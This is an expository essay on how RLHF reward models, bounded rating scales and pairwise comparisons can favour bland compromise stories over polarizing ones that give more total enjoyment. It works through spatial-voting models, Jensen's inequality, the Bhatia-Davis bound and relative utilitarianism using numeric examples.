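# When maximizing average ratings penalizes polarizing creative works

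## Readers, scores and the two-story example

Language models that write stories, poems or scripts are usually trained in part on human judgements. People rate samples of a model's writing or choose between them, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more of what scored well. Readers often disagree about fiction. Some love a strange or difficult story that others dislike, while a blander story mildly pleases nearly everybody. A model trained to raise an average score may then produce more stories like the bland one. That can be the right outcome, because the bland story may give readers more enjoyment in total, but training can also favour it when the divisive story gives more. We need some arithmetic to tell these two cases apart, starting with how judgements are turned into a score.

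### From judgements to a trained model

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) divides into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A developer trains a language model to follow instructions, collects human preferences and fits a reward model to them, and then optimizes the language model against the reward model. The reward model, typically a language model with its output layer replaced, takes in a text and returns one number. In the last step, the language model writes many samples, which the reward model scores without any reader seeing them. The training algorithm then adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring writing more likely.

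Readers can rate a single text, for instance from 1 ("very poor") to 5 ("excellent"), or compare two texts and pick one. Lambert reports that developers commonly train on comparisons and keep ratings as supplementary information. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) describes a different method of fitting a reward model to each kind of data. With ratings, the developer uses regression to fit the model's score to the ratings people gave. If the regression minimizes squared error, the best score for a text is the mean of its ratings.

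With pairwise choices, the developer normally assumes the Bradley-Terry model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey, give it as

probability that a reader chooses A over B = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here r is the reward and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a large lead for A gives a probability close to 1. Fitting means finding the rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference r(A) − r(B), so adding 5 to every reward leaves the probabilities unchanged, and a reward of 3 has no meaning by itself.

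It is unclear which form of data makes the better reward model. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compared the two on the same underlying samples and found that regression performed much better, whereas earlier work on models of about 70 billion parameters had found them similar. These results are about benchmark performance, however, and don't show how either method treats a text that divides its readers.

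The developer then adjusts the language model to maximize the reward model's average score over the texts it produces, minus a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. The penalty is λ times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of different texts have changed. The developer can instead use best-of-n selection, which takes less computation to set up. The model writes n candidates, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score.

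Researchers already apply all this to fiction. In *StoryAlign*, Xia, Peng and colleagues (2026) assembled roughly 100,000 pairs of stories, each with one story marked as preferred, and trained a reward model on them for best-of-n selection. About 6,000 of the pairs consist of two human-written stories from Douban, a Chinese platform, and the one with more readers counts as preferred, so a single label represents the preference of a whole public. In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) went further and used a reward model to train a story generator with reinforcement learning. They started from more than 4,000 pairs judged by professional screenwriters, whose labels record which story they preferred but not why. To get more data, they had several language models judge further pairs and kept only those on which all the models agreed. The resulting reward model matched human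 judgements 68% of the time.

In the standard set-up, the reward model receives the text of a story but not the identity of the reader who judged it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context: anything that affects a judgement but is not given to the reward model. Pooling judgements in this way assumes that aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree, as *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) explains. That is reasonable if the disagreement comes from slips of attention. But if three readers in ten really do love a story and the other seven dislike it, there is no single preference to recover. The reward then summarizes two groups, and the outcome depends on how the training method combines their judgements.

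### Two stories

The *utility* of a work for a reader is how much that reader values it, and it can be negative. *Average utility* is the mean of a work's utility over all readers. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, also use average utility as their standard. They regard it as a minimal one, since a method that claims to serve a varied population should at least do well by its members on average. A *polarizing work* is one whose utility varies widely because some readers love it and others dislike it. A *compromise work* is one that nearly all readers like mildly and few love.

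Take a polarizing story P and a compromise story C, and suppose that every reader gets the same story.

| Story | Utility for 30% of readers | Utility for 70% of readers | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 10 | −1 | 2.3 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The average for P is 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−1) = 3 − 0.7 = 2.3. Across 100 readers, P yields 230 units of enjoyment and C yields 100, but 70 of the readers prefer C.

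The numbers are invented, and chosen so that most readers prefer C but P has the higher average utility. If the enthusiasts valued P at 5 instead of 10, its average would fall to 0.8, and C would have the higher average too. The two averages are equal when the enthusiasts value P at about 5.7. The example provides a case where P should win by the standard of average utility, so that one can check whether a given training method favors it. It is not evidence that polarizing stories should generally win.

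Adding one reader's 10 to another's −1 assumes that a unit of utility means the same for both. No one has measured whether it does. Gölz and colleagues make the same assumption, examined below, when they place every user's utility on a shared scale from 0 to 1.

### The mean of g(utility)

The scoring rules that matter here differ a good deal in practice, but all of them fit one form:

score of a story = mean over readers of g(utility).

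The *scoring function* g turns a reader's utility into the score that goes into the average. If readers could report their utilities exactly, and the developer fitted a reward model to the reports by least squares, g(u) would equal u. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that this kind of regression recovers average utility even when the model has no information about who is reporting. If readers use a rating scale with a top mark, g stops rising once utility is high enough to earn that mark. When readers choose between a story and one fixed rival that they all value equally, g is the probability that a reader with a given utility picks the story, so under the Bradley-Terry model it is a logistic curve. The Borda count, a voting rule that reappears when many readers' comparisons are pooled, also averages scores of this kind, although Siththaranjan and colleagues show that g may then differ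 from reader to reader.

The form does exclude some rules, such as ranking stories by median utility. The median is −1 for P and 1 for C, so a developer who followed that rule would choose C without using any g.

Under full maximization, only the order of the two scores matters. (With a KL penalty, the size of the gap matters too.) Adding a constant to g or multiplying it by a positive number therefore doesn't change which story wins. For example, adding 1 to each utility and dividing by 11 puts P and C on a scale from 0 to 1. Their averages become 0.30 and 0.18, so P stays ahead. A nonlinear g, however, can change which story wins.

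How much it may bend before the order flips is easy to work out. P outscores C when

0.3 × g(10) + 0.7 × g(−1) > g(1),

which rearranges to

g(10) − g(1) > 7/3 × (g(1) − g(−1)).

The left side is the score an enthusiast gains from reading P instead of C. The bracket on the right is the score one of the other readers loses, multiplied by 7/3 because there are more of those readers. With g(u) = u, the gain is 9 and the loss is 2, a ratio of 4.5, which is well above 7/3, so P wins. C wins only if the scoring function cuts that ratio by about half, to below 7/3.

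### What spread does to a score

The general rule about bending is Jensen's inequality. It is easiest to see with two stories that have the same average utility. Suppose one story has utility 5 for everybody, and another has utility 1 for half of its readers and 9 for the other half. Both average 5. Their scores under three different scoring functions are:

| Scoring function | Utility 5 for all | Utility 1 for half, 9 for half |
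|---|---|---|
| g(u) = √u | 2.24 | 2 |
| g(u) = 2u + 3 | 13 | 13 |
| g(u) = u² | 25 | 41 |

The square root is *concave*, so each further unit of utility adds less to the score than the one before. Going from 5 up to 9 adds 0.76, while going from 5 down to 1 subtracts 1.24, so the readers who like the divided story more cannot make up for those who like it less. The square is *convex*, so each further unit adds more than the one before, and the enthusiasts more than make up for the loss. With a straight line, the gain and the loss cancel exactly.

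Jensen's inequality extends this to any distribution of readers. The mean of g(utility) is never higher than g of the mean utility if g is concave, and never lower if g is convex. In the concave case, the curve lies on or below its tangent line at the mean utility, so each reader's g(utility) is at most the height of the line at that reader's utility. Because the line is straight, the average of those heights is its height at the mean utility, which is g of the mean utility.

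Moving from the uniform story to the divided one raises some readers' utilities and lowers others' while leaving the average unchanged, which economists call a *mean-preserving spread*. Under a concave g, such a spread can never raise a story's score. It is a narrower condition than higher variance, because two stories can have equal averages and different variances without either being a spread of the other. Which one scores higher then depends on the choice of concave g. For a smooth g and a moderate spread, the loss in score is roughly half the variance times the curvature of g at the mean. In the square-root case, this estimate is 0.18 and the true loss is 0.24.

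Jensen's inequality does not settle whether P or C scores higher, because P's average utility is 2.3 and C's is 1. A concave g lowers P's score because P's utilities are spread out, while C has no spread and loses nothing. C overtakes P only if P's loss from spread is larger than g(2.3) − g(1), the value of P's lead on the scoring function's scale. Suppose that g counts utility in full up to 1 and at a discount above that. With a mild discount, where each unit above 1 counts for 0.6, P scores 1.22 and still beats C, which scores 1. With a steeper discount, where each unit counts for 0.4, P scores 0.68 and loses.

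Many scoring functions are neither concave nor convex throughout. The logistic curve, for example, is convex at the low end and concave at the high end. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that an S-shaped g gives too little weight to both very negative and very positive utilities, so it understates how strongly readers hate or love a story. Whether a spread in readers' utilities lowers a story's score under such a curve depends on where those utilities fall on it.

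Taking a mean therefore does not in itself penalize disagreement. With g(u) = u, story P wins by 2.3 to 1 although seven readers in ten dislike it, and it would score the same if every reader valued it at 2.3. A penalty on polarizing work has to come from one of two other possible sources. The first is readers' tastes. If readers like a middle-of-the-road story nearly as much as the story that suits them best, the compromise has the higher average utility, and a developer who knew exactly how much every reader enjoyed each story would still choose it. The second is the way readers report their utility before it is averaged, by reducing it to a mark on a five-point scale or a choice between two texts. A compromise that wins only because of this reduction would lose to P if the developer knew every reader's exact enjoyment.

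## When a compromise has the highest average utility

When g(u) = u, only readers' tastes can give a compromise the highest average utility. Political scientists have long studied a similar problem, called spatial voting. In their models, voters and policies have positions on a line, and voters like a policy less the further it is from their own position. For stories, the line can represent any quality on which readers differ, such as how experimental the prose is.

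### Two camps on a line

In a simple model, half of the readers have their ideal story at −1, which represents plain prose, and the other half have theirs at +1, which represents experimental prose. A polarizing story is at one of these two points, or *poles*, so it matches one camp's ideal and is two units from the other's. A compromise is at the midpoint, 0, one unit from every reader's ideal. Which has the higher average utility depends on how utility falls with d, the distance between a story and a reader's ideal.

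| Utility at distance d | Average at the midpoint | Average at either pole | Higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| −d² | −1 | −2 | Midpoint |
| −d | −1 | −1 | Tie |
| exp(−d) | 0.37 | 0.57 | Poles |

Utility here is 0 for a perfect match and becomes more negative the further a story is from one. Under squared distance, a story at one pole has a utility of 0 for one camp and −4 for the other, while a story at the midpoint has a utility of −1 for everyone. Under absolute distance, moving a story towards one camp raises that camp's utility by as much as it lowers the other's, so every story between the camps has an average of −1.

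When utility decays exponentially with distance, the midpoint has the lowest average of any position between the camps, which is the opposite of the result for squared distance. A pole gives one camp 1 and the other 0.14, whereas the midpoint gives everybody 0.37. At position x, the average is (e^x + e^(−x)) / (2e), which is smallest at x = 0 and rises towards either pole.

All three results follow from one comparison. The midpoint gives every reader u(1), the utility at distance 1, and a pole gives half of them u(0) and the other half u(2). The midpoint therefore beats the poles when

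u(0) − u(1) < u(1) − u(2),

that is, when the first unit of distance costs a reader less than the second. Under squared distance the two costs are 1 and 3, under absolute distance they are both 1, and under exponential decay they are 0.63 and 0.23. A compromise does well if readers tolerate small departures from their ideal and resent large ones. A pole does well if only a near-exact match pleases, because readers who are already one unit away have little left to lose.

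### Mean, median or pole

The camps need not be equal. Suppose that 70% of readers are at −1 and 30% at +1. With squared distance, the best story is now at −0.4, the mean of all readers' ideals. To see why, write m for that mean and t for a reader's ideal. Then

average of (x − t)² = (x − m)² + average of (t − m)².

The last term is the variance of readers' ideals, which doesn't depend on the story, so average utility is highest at x = m. At −0.4 the average utility is −0.84, compared with −1 at the midpoint and −1.2 at the larger camp's pole. This holds even if no reader's ideal is near m. For example, if two equal camps were at −10 and +10, a story at 0 would still have the highest average utility.

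With absolute distance, the best story is the median reader's ideal. Moving a story slightly to the right helps every reader whose ideal is further right and hurts every reader whose ideal is further left by the same amount, so it raises average utility as long as more readers are on the right. Here the median reader is at −1, where average utility is −0.6. McMurray (2011), in *Ideology as Opinion*, takes both the mean result for quadratic utility and the median result for tent-shaped utility from earlier work by Davis and Hinich. With exponential decay, the larger camp's pole also has the highest average utility, 0.74.

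The median also appears in a voting theorem that is easy to confuse with the result for absolute distance. *Aggregation and Social Choice* (Caplin and Nalebuff, 1991) summarizes Duncan Black's 1948 proof that the median voter's favourite option beats any alternative in a majority vote. Black's theorem requires only that preferences be *single-peaked*, meaning that each voter has one favourite position and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. All three shapes in the table are single-peaked, so in the 70/30 case the story at −1 wins a majority vote against any other story, whichever shape describes readers' tastes.

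A compromise can have the highest average utility even when most readers would vote against it, because average utility depends on how much each reader gains or loses. Under squared distance, moving the story from −1 to −0.4 lowers utility by 0.36 for each member of the majority and raises it by 2.04 for each member of the minority. Average utility rises by 0.36, although seven readers in ten would vote against the move.

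Maximizing average utility never favours the smaller camp's ideal if both camps have the same utility curve. Any story nearer to the smaller camp has a mirror image across the midpoint that swaps the two camps' utilities, so more readers get the higher one. Assuming the same curve for every reader leaves out the differences in intensity that put story P ahead of C.

### The two-width condition

Exponential decay has a sharp point at the ideal, so that even a tiny departure costs something noticeable. A Gaussian, or bell-shaped, curve has a rounded top instead:

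u(d) = exp(−d²/(2s²)).

The width s measures a reader's tolerance. Utility falls fastest at distance s, where it is 0.61 of its maximum. Within that distance, each further step away reduces utility by more than the one before, much as with squared distance. Beyond it, each step reduces utility by less than the one before, as with exponential decay.

With two equal camps, the midpoint has the highest average exactly when their ideals lie no more than 2s apart. The proof begins with the second derivative of the curve:

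u″(d) = (1/s²) × (d²/s² − 1) × exp(−d²/(2s²)).

Every reader is the same distance d from the midpoint, where d is half the gap between the camps, so the second derivative of average utility there is u″(d). The slope at the midpoint is zero by symmetry. If d is less than s, the second derivative is negative and the midpoint is a peak. If d is greater than s, the second derivative is positive and the midpoint is the bottom of a dip. If d equals s, the second derivative is zero, but the fourth derivative is negative, so the midpoint is still a peak.

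This shows only that the midpoint has higher average utility than nearby points. There is no higher peak elsewhere because the average of two such curves never has more than two peaks. If there were a peak on one side of the midpoint, symmetry would require another on the other side, making three peaks in total.

*Is Human Height Bimodal?* (Schilling, Watkins and Watkins, 2002) uses this argument to examine whether the combined heights of men and women form a distribution with two peaks, as statistics textbooks often claim. The paper traces the result back to Helguerro in 1904. In US survey data, the mean heights of men and women differ by 5.2 inches and each group has a standard deviation of nearly 3 inches, so the groups overlap too much to produce a second peak. The algebra is the same for stories, with average utility in place of the number of people at each height.

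For camps at −1 and +1, the gap is 2 and the condition becomes s ≥ 1:

| Width s | Gap in widths | Average at the midpoint | Average at either pole | Best position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.61 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 2.5 | 0.46 | 0.52 | −0.88 or +0.88 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 0.14 | 0.50 | almost −1 or +1 |

At a tolerance width of 2, the compromise gives every reader a utility of 0.88, while a pole gives one camp 1 and the other 0.61. At a width of 0.5, a pole still gives its own camp 1 but gives the other almost nothing, and the compromise gives each reader only 0.14 because it is too far from both camps' ideals for their narrower tolerance. The ideals are the same in both cases, and only the tolerance differs.

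The condition assumes the developer can choose any position. If the only options are a story at the midpoint and one at each pole, the midpoint story has the highest average utility up to a gap of about 2.2 widths. Between 2 and 2.2 widths, the ideal story would be slightly to one side of the midpoint.

Near the threshold, a compromise and a story closer to one camp get almost the same average rating. Cook (2022) points out in *How flat is a normal mixture on top?* that the average of two bell curves is very flat on top when their centres are exactly two widths apart. With s = 1, a story halfway between the midpoint and a pole has an average of 0.604, compared with 0.607 at the midpoint. As the camps move further apart, the dip at the midpoint deepens slowly, and Schilling and colleagues calculate that it reaches 36% when the gap is about three widths.

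Unequal camps make a second peak less likely. Schilling and colleagues find that with a 70/30 split and equal widths, the curve has two peaks only if the gap exceeds about 2.7 widths. Below that, the single best position lies on the larger camp's side of the midpoint. With 70% of readers at −1 and 30% at +1, it is −0.5 for a width of 2 and −0.86 for a width of 1. It approaches −0.4, the mean of the readers' ideals, as they become more tolerant, and −1 as they become less tolerant.

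### Which shape fits creative work

The squared-distance curve seems wrong for books that are far from a reader's ideal. It implies that the gorier a novel already is, the more each further increase in gore bothers a reader who can't stand horror. Such a reader has probably given up on the book by then and hardly notices.

Carroll, Lewis and colleagues (2012), in *The Structure of Utility in Spatial Models of Voting*, make the same point with a legislator who wants no new fighter jets and must choose between building 1,000 and 998. With quadratic utility, the legislator cares more about this choice than about one between 60 and 58, but with Gaussian utility, the legislator is nearly indifferent between 1,000 and 998. The researchers tested the two curves on voting records with a model that blends them, where a weight of 0 is purely quadratic and 1 is purely Gaussian. For the US Senate of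 2005–07, the estimated weight was 0.996, even though they started the estimation from values chosen to favour the quadratic curve. They found similar weights for most other Congresses, the Supreme Court and the European Parliament.

The estimate comes from votes on bills, not enjoyment of stories, and depends on assumptions about the random influences on each vote. Carroll and colleagues use the curve to describe legislators' choices, as if legislators had such utilities. But they also give a psychological reason to expect the same shape more widely. In experiments by Roger Shepard and others, people judged how similar two lights or sounds were, and perceived similarity fell exponentially with the difference between them. If perception is also slightly inaccurate, the expected response becomes Gaussian. If readers' enjoyment depends on how similar a story seems to their ideal, then its curve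 should have a rounded top and flat tails. I take this as moderate support for the Gaussian curve in fiction. With that curve, whether a compromise has the highest average utility depends on how the gap between the camps compares with the readers' tolerance.

Readers may also differ in tolerance. Carroll and colleagues estimated a separate width for each legislator and found that those with extreme positions generally had narrower curves than moderates, although a narrow curve is hard to distinguish from less random voting. Such differences can decide which story has the highest average utility. If the camp at −1 has a width of 2 and an equally large camp at +1 has a width of 0.5, the picky camp's ideal story averages 0.80, compared with 0.51 for the midpoint and 0.50 for the tolerant camp's ideal, because tolerant readers still get 0.61 from it. Even if picky readers make up only 30% of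 the public, their ideal narrowly beats the majority's, by 0.72 to 0.70.

Güçlütürk, Jacobs and van Lier (2016), in *Liking versus Complexity*, asked 30 people to rate 144 abstract computer-generated images. Average liking first rose with complexity and then fell. When the researchers grouped participants by their ratings, they found that 20 people preferred simpler images and 10 preferred more complex ones. If liking had followed a straight line in both groups, the average would have been a straight line too. The peak in the middle must therefore come from curvature in at least one group's liking, and a compromise does well when liking curves this way.

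Results for music were different. *Decomposing Complexity Preferences for Music* (Güçlütürk and van Lier, 2019) analysed ratings of 25 song excerpts by 353 listeners and again found two groups with opposite tastes, of 190 and 163 people. But average liking hardly changed with complexity, and neither the slope nor the curvature of the fitted curve differed reliably from zero. This resembles the tie under absolute distance, where a compromise is no better or worse than a pole.

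Neither study establishes whether tastes fall into distinct groups or vary smoothly. The researchers ran their grouping method only with two or more groups, so it would have divided people even if they formed a single group or their tastes varied smoothly. They also rescaled the ratings to make participants comparable, which removes differences in how strongly people feel. Still, the two results show that opposite tastes alone don't determine whether a compromise gets the highest average rating.

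### When the midpoint is not a real option

On the line, a story at 0 differs from stories at the poles only in its distance from readers' ideals. Actual stories halfway between two styles may have other faults. A cross between a locked-room mystery and a prose poem could end up with a puzzle too vague to solve and language too plain to be worth rereading. McMurray describes a similar case in economic policy, where a large stimulus is the best response to a recession under one theory and no stimulus is best under another. A medium-sized stimulus limits the damage from choosing the wrong theory but is not the best policy under either.

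This kind of incoherence lowers every reader's enjoyment of a work at the midpoint but doesn't affect works at the poles. Under squared distance, the midpoint's average utility is 1 higher than a pole's, so a pole comes out ahead if incoherence lowers enjoyment by more than 1. With Gaussian curves of width 2, the midpoint's lead is only 0.08, or 8% of the enjoyment a reader gets from a perfect match. Under absolute distance, any reduction is enough to put a pole ahead.

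Adding more qualities to the model, such as pace or darkness, does not remove this problem. If there are two camps and only straight-line distance matters, the best story still lies on the line between their ideals, because any story off that line is further from both camps than the nearest story on it. With many groups of readers, the mean of all their ideals is still best if utility falls with squared distance. Black's median result does not carry over in the same way. Caplin and Nalebuff show that, under certain conditions, no rival can defeat the mean voter's ideal if winning requires 64% of the vote. These results do not show whether anyone could write a good story at the mean.

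The artists Vitaly Komar and Alexander Melamid made a joke of this difficulty with their painting *America's Most Wanted*. According to the University Art Museum, in 1994 they commissioned a market-research firm to poll Americans about their taste in art, then based the painting on the answers, including the preferred size, that of a dishwasher. People can like each feature of a painting separately without liking the painting that combines them. However, the project is not an example of two opposed camps. In a reply to a letter archived by Rhizome, the artists said they had expected Americans to have diverse tastes, but that the poll had contradicted them.

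## How a bounded rating scale limits the weight of love

The comparison of poles and midpoints assumed that the developer knows exactly how much each reader enjoys each story. In practice, readers rate stories on a short scale, often 1 to 5, and any enjoyment beyond what earns the top mark goes unrecorded. This loss can reverse the order of P and C.

### From utility to a mark

Suppose each reader's rating is 3 plus their utility, limited to a scale of 1 to 5. An indifferent reader gives 3, anyone whose utility is 2 or more gives 5, and anyone whose utility is −2 or less gives 1.

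| Story | Rating from 30% of readers | Rating from 70% of readers | Average rating | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 | 2 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| C | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 1 |

The enthusiasts value P 9 units more than C and would give it a 13 if there were no cut-off, but with the cut-off they give it only one mark more than C. The other readers' dislike is mild enough to fit on the scale, so their loss of 2 counts in full. The cut-off therefore reduces the ratio of gain to loss from 4.5 to 0.5, and P wins only if that ratio is above 7/3.

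Collecting more ratings doesn't help, because a reward model that learned the average ratings perfectly would still score P at 2.9 and C at 4.0.

The cut-off also changes which revisions of P training would reward. Doubling the enthusiasts' enjoyment from 10 to 20 would add 3 to average utility but leave the average rating unchanged. Another revision might lower the enthusiasts' enjoyment from 10 to 2 but move seven of the other 70 readers from −1 to 0. The enthusiasts would still give 5, and the seven would give 3 instead of 2, so the average rating would rise by 0.07 even though average utility would fall by 2.33.

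### How many enthusiasts a polarizing story needs

Let M be the top mark, which enthusiasts give to the polarizing story. Let d be the mark it gets from readers who dislike it, and k the mark that everyone gives the compromise. If a share q of readers are enthusiasts, the polarizing story wins when

qM + (1 − q)d > k, which rearranges to q > (k − d)/(M − d).

For P to match C's average rating, enthusiasts must make up (4 − 2)/(5 − 2), or two thirds, of readers. Using exact utilities instead of marks, the same formula gives (1 + 1)/(10 + 1), or 18%, as the share at which P matches C's average enjoyment. If enthusiasts make up between 18% and 67% of readers, C gets the higher rating although P gives more enjoyment. The 67% doesn't depend on how much enthusiasts love P, because they would still give it a 5 if they valued it at 100.

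The required share rises as the compromise improves:

| Everyone's utility for the compromise | Its rating | Enthusiasts needed, cut-off ratings | Enthusiasts needed, exact utilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 33% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 3.5 | 50% | 14% |
| 1 | 4 | 67% | 18% |
| 1.5 | 4.5 | 83% | 23% |
| 1.8 | 4.8 | 93% | 25% |

A small improvement in the compromise matters much more on the cut-off scale, because only three marks separate dislike from the top. If everyone values the compromise at 2, it averages 5, the top mark, and no story with even one dissenter can match that average.

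On the current scale, with enthusiasts fixed at 30% of readers, P could beat C only if the rest rated it above about 3.6, so they would have to like it too. If the scale had more marks at the top, and each unit of utility were still worth one mark, P would win once the top mark was above about 8.7. That mark corresponds to a utility of 5.7, the level of enthusiasm at which the two stories have equal average utility.

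### A wide enough scale does no harm

A maximum rating does no harm if the scale covers the full range of readers' utilities. Suppose that no reader values any story above 10 or below −10, and that everyone's rating is 3 plus one fifth of their utility. The enthusiasts give P a 5 and the others give it 2.8, for an average of 3.46. Everyone gives C a 3.2, so P wins. Ratings rise linearly with utility over the whole range, so average ratings put the two stories in the same order as average utilities.

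A scale that compresses high utilities can penalize P even if it cuts nothing off. Suppose that ratings equal 3 plus utility up to a utility of 1, and that utilities from 1 to 10 are spread evenly over ratings from 4 to 5. A reader who values a story at 8 gives it 4.78, and one who values it at 10 gives it 5, so their ratings still differ. But P's average is again 2.9 and C's is 4.0. A developer who knew this scale could convert each rating back into a utility before averaging, and P would win. A cut-off makes that conversion impossible, because a 5 could stand for a utility of 2 or of 10.

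If readers can give only whole marks, the wide scale can favour a polarizing story over a compromise with higher average utility. Each mark covers five units of utility, so everything from mild dislike to mild liking rounds to 3. P still beats C, by 3.6 to 3. But a story that 10% of readers value at 10 and the rest at −2 has an average rating of 3.2, despite an average utility of −0.8. It therefore beats a compromise that everyone values at 2, which is rated 3.

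Readers would probably not use a scale with such large steps anyway. If most of the stories they read are worth between −2 and 2 to them, they would give almost everything a 3. They need smaller steps to tell ordinary stories apart, but with only five marks, smaller steps make the scale too short to show how much the best stories are worth to them.

### Cutting off dislike

The effect reverses at the bottom of the scale. If we change the sign of every utility in the example of the two stories, the polarizing story has a utility of −10 for 30% of readers, who might find it deeply upsetting, and 1 for the other 70%. The compromise has a utility of −1 for everyone. The average utilities are −2.3 for the polarizing story and −1 for the compromise, so the compromise should win.

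On the cut-off scale, the upset readers give the polarizing story a 1 and the others give it a 4, for an average of 3.1. The compromise gets 2. The polarizing story wins because the lowest mark reflects little of how upset those readers are, just as the highest mark reflected little of the enthusiasm for P.

The scoring function here is flat at the bottom, straight in the middle and flat again at the top. When a story's readers are spread across a bend, Jensen's inequality implies that the bend near the top lowers the story's score and the bend near the bottom raises it. Only the top bend affects P, because its enthusiasts like it more than the top rating can express, while none of its other readers fall below the bottom of the scale.

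When a story has both passionate admirers and detractors, the lowest rating limits how much the detractors can pull down its average, which partly offsets the limit the highest rating puts on admirers. If enthusiasts give the story 5 and readers who hate it give it 1, more than 75% of readers must be enthusiasts for it to beat a compromise rated 4. If the scale continued downwards, so that a utility of −10 counted as a rating of −7, the threshold would be about 92%.

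### What a high average rules out

A bounded scale also limits how much readers can disagree about a story with a given average rating. The limit is the Bhatia-Davis inequality, which takes its name from *A better bound on the variance* (Bhatia and Davis, 2000). If m is the lowest mark and M the highest, then

variance ≤ (M − mean) × (mean − m).

Every rating r is between the lowest mark m and the highest mark M, so (M − r)(r − m) is never negative, and neither is its average over readers. Multiplying out and rearranging shows that the average of r² is at most (M + m) × mean − Mm. Subtracting the square of the mean from both sides shows that the variance is at most (M − mean)(mean − m). The two are equal only if every reader gives either the lowest mark or the highest.

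On a 1-to-5 scale, the ceiling falls quickly as the average approaches 5:

| Average rating | Largest possible variance | Largest possible standard deviation | Share of readers giving 1 at that maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 50% |
| 4.5 | 1.75 | 1.32 | 12.5% |
| 4.8 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 5% |

A story that averages 3 out of 5 may have split its readers equally between ones and fives, or every reader may have given it a 3. A story that averages 4.8 can't have split its readers this way. Even if the readers who dislike it give it a 2 instead of a 1, they can make up at most 6.7% of the total, because each 2 is three points below the maximum and the average is only 0.2 below it. In P's case, 70% of readers give it a 2, so its average can't exceed 2.9, which it already reaches because everyone else gives it a 5.

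Ratings of works at the very top of a rating table therefore can't vary much, whatever people's tastes. Readers may still differ widely in how much they enjoyed those works, since some who gave a 5 may have valued the story at 2 and others at 10. Ratings at the very bottom of the table also vary little, for the same reason. If a set of ratings shows less disagreement about the highest-rated works, the scale alone may explain at least part of that pattern.

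A story that everyone values at only 2 reveals the scale's penalty on divisive works. Its average utility is slightly lower than P's, and so is its rating on the wide scale, at 3.4 against 3.46, but it gets a perfect 5 on the cut-off scale. The absence of divisive works from the top doesn't by itself show a penalty, because the inequality also holds on the wide scale, where P wins as it should, and a story that everyone valued at 10 would deserve its place above P.

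### When each reader stretches the scale

So far, all readers have used the same rule to turn utility into a mark. Suppose instead that each reader gives 1 to the worse of the two stories and 5 to the better, however much their utilities differ. P gets 5 from 30% of readers and 1 from 70%, an average of 2.2. C gets 5 from 70% and 1 from 30%, an average of 3.8.

If every reader gives 5 to the story they prefer and 1 to the other, a story's average is 1 plus 4 times the share of readers who prefer it. The story that most readers prefer therefore always wins, as it would in a majority vote. The same is true of any two scores, as long as the preferred story gets the higher one. WhyDoMath's *Generalizing Majority Rule* gives the algebra for any two-candidate election in which each voter awards a fixed higher number of points to one candidate and a fixed lower number to the other.

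Economists have studied a general version of this rescaling as a way to compare people's welfare. Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, define a rule that rescales each person's utilities so that their worst option is 0 and their best is 1, then adds them up. They prove that it is the only rule satisfying a weakened version of the axioms in Kenneth Arrow's theorem on the impossibility of a fair voting system. Dhillon (1995), in *Extended Paretian Rules and Relative Utilitarianism*, derives the same rule from different axioms and describes the result as nearly extending a classic theorem on majority rule to more than two options. The rule weights each person's utilities by one divided by the distance between their best and worst options. With only P and C available, that distance is 9 for an enthusiast and 2 for anyone else, so a unit of an enthusiast's enjoyment counts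 for less than a quarter as much as a unit of another reader's.

With more than two stories, rescaling does record some intensity. Suppose we add a third story, Z, which the 70% value at −10 and the enthusiasts value at 1, the same as C. The enthusiasts' marks for P and C don't change. The other readers now give Z the lowest mark, and because their dislike of P is mild by comparison, they raise P to 4.3 and keep C at 5. P's average rises to 4.5 while C's stays at 3.8, so adding a story that nobody likes best moves P from second place to first.

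Critics of relative utilitarianism have long objected to this, as Fleurbaey and Zuber (2021) recount in *Fair Utilitarianism*. Arrow's original axioms forbid it because they require the ranking of two options to depend only on how people rank those two. Dhillon and Mertens drop the part of that requirement that prevents a social ranking from reflecting how strongly people feel. This is hard to avoid if the only evidence of strength of feeling comes from comparisons with other options. A reader's choice between P and C doesn't show whether the preference is strong, but comparing both with Z gives some indication.

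Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, explain what the rescaled numbers measure. A reader can have a story for certain or enter a lottery between their favourite story and their least favourite. If they would choose the lottery only if the chance of getting the favourite is at least 80%, the story's rescaled utility is 0.8. Karni and Weymark's principle of impartiality adds that society should be indifferent when two people have opposed preferences of equal strength and nobody else has a preference. With only P and C on offer, every reader's preference has the maximum strength of 1, so each enthusiast's preference offsets that of one reader who prefers C, and 40 readers who prefer C remain.

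Rescaling everyone's ratings so that their best and worst options count equally treats people as having the same capacity for well-being, even if they in fact differ. Fleurbaey and Zuber describe a long-running dispute over this assumption. Critics doubt that the best and worst options mean the same to everyone. For example, a gamble over a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. Defenders answer that rescaling is a rule of fairness and doesn't require people to feel the same. A developer therefore can't use rescaled ratings to settle whether P gives more enjoyment in total, because rescaling removes by assumption the difference in intensity that put P ahead.

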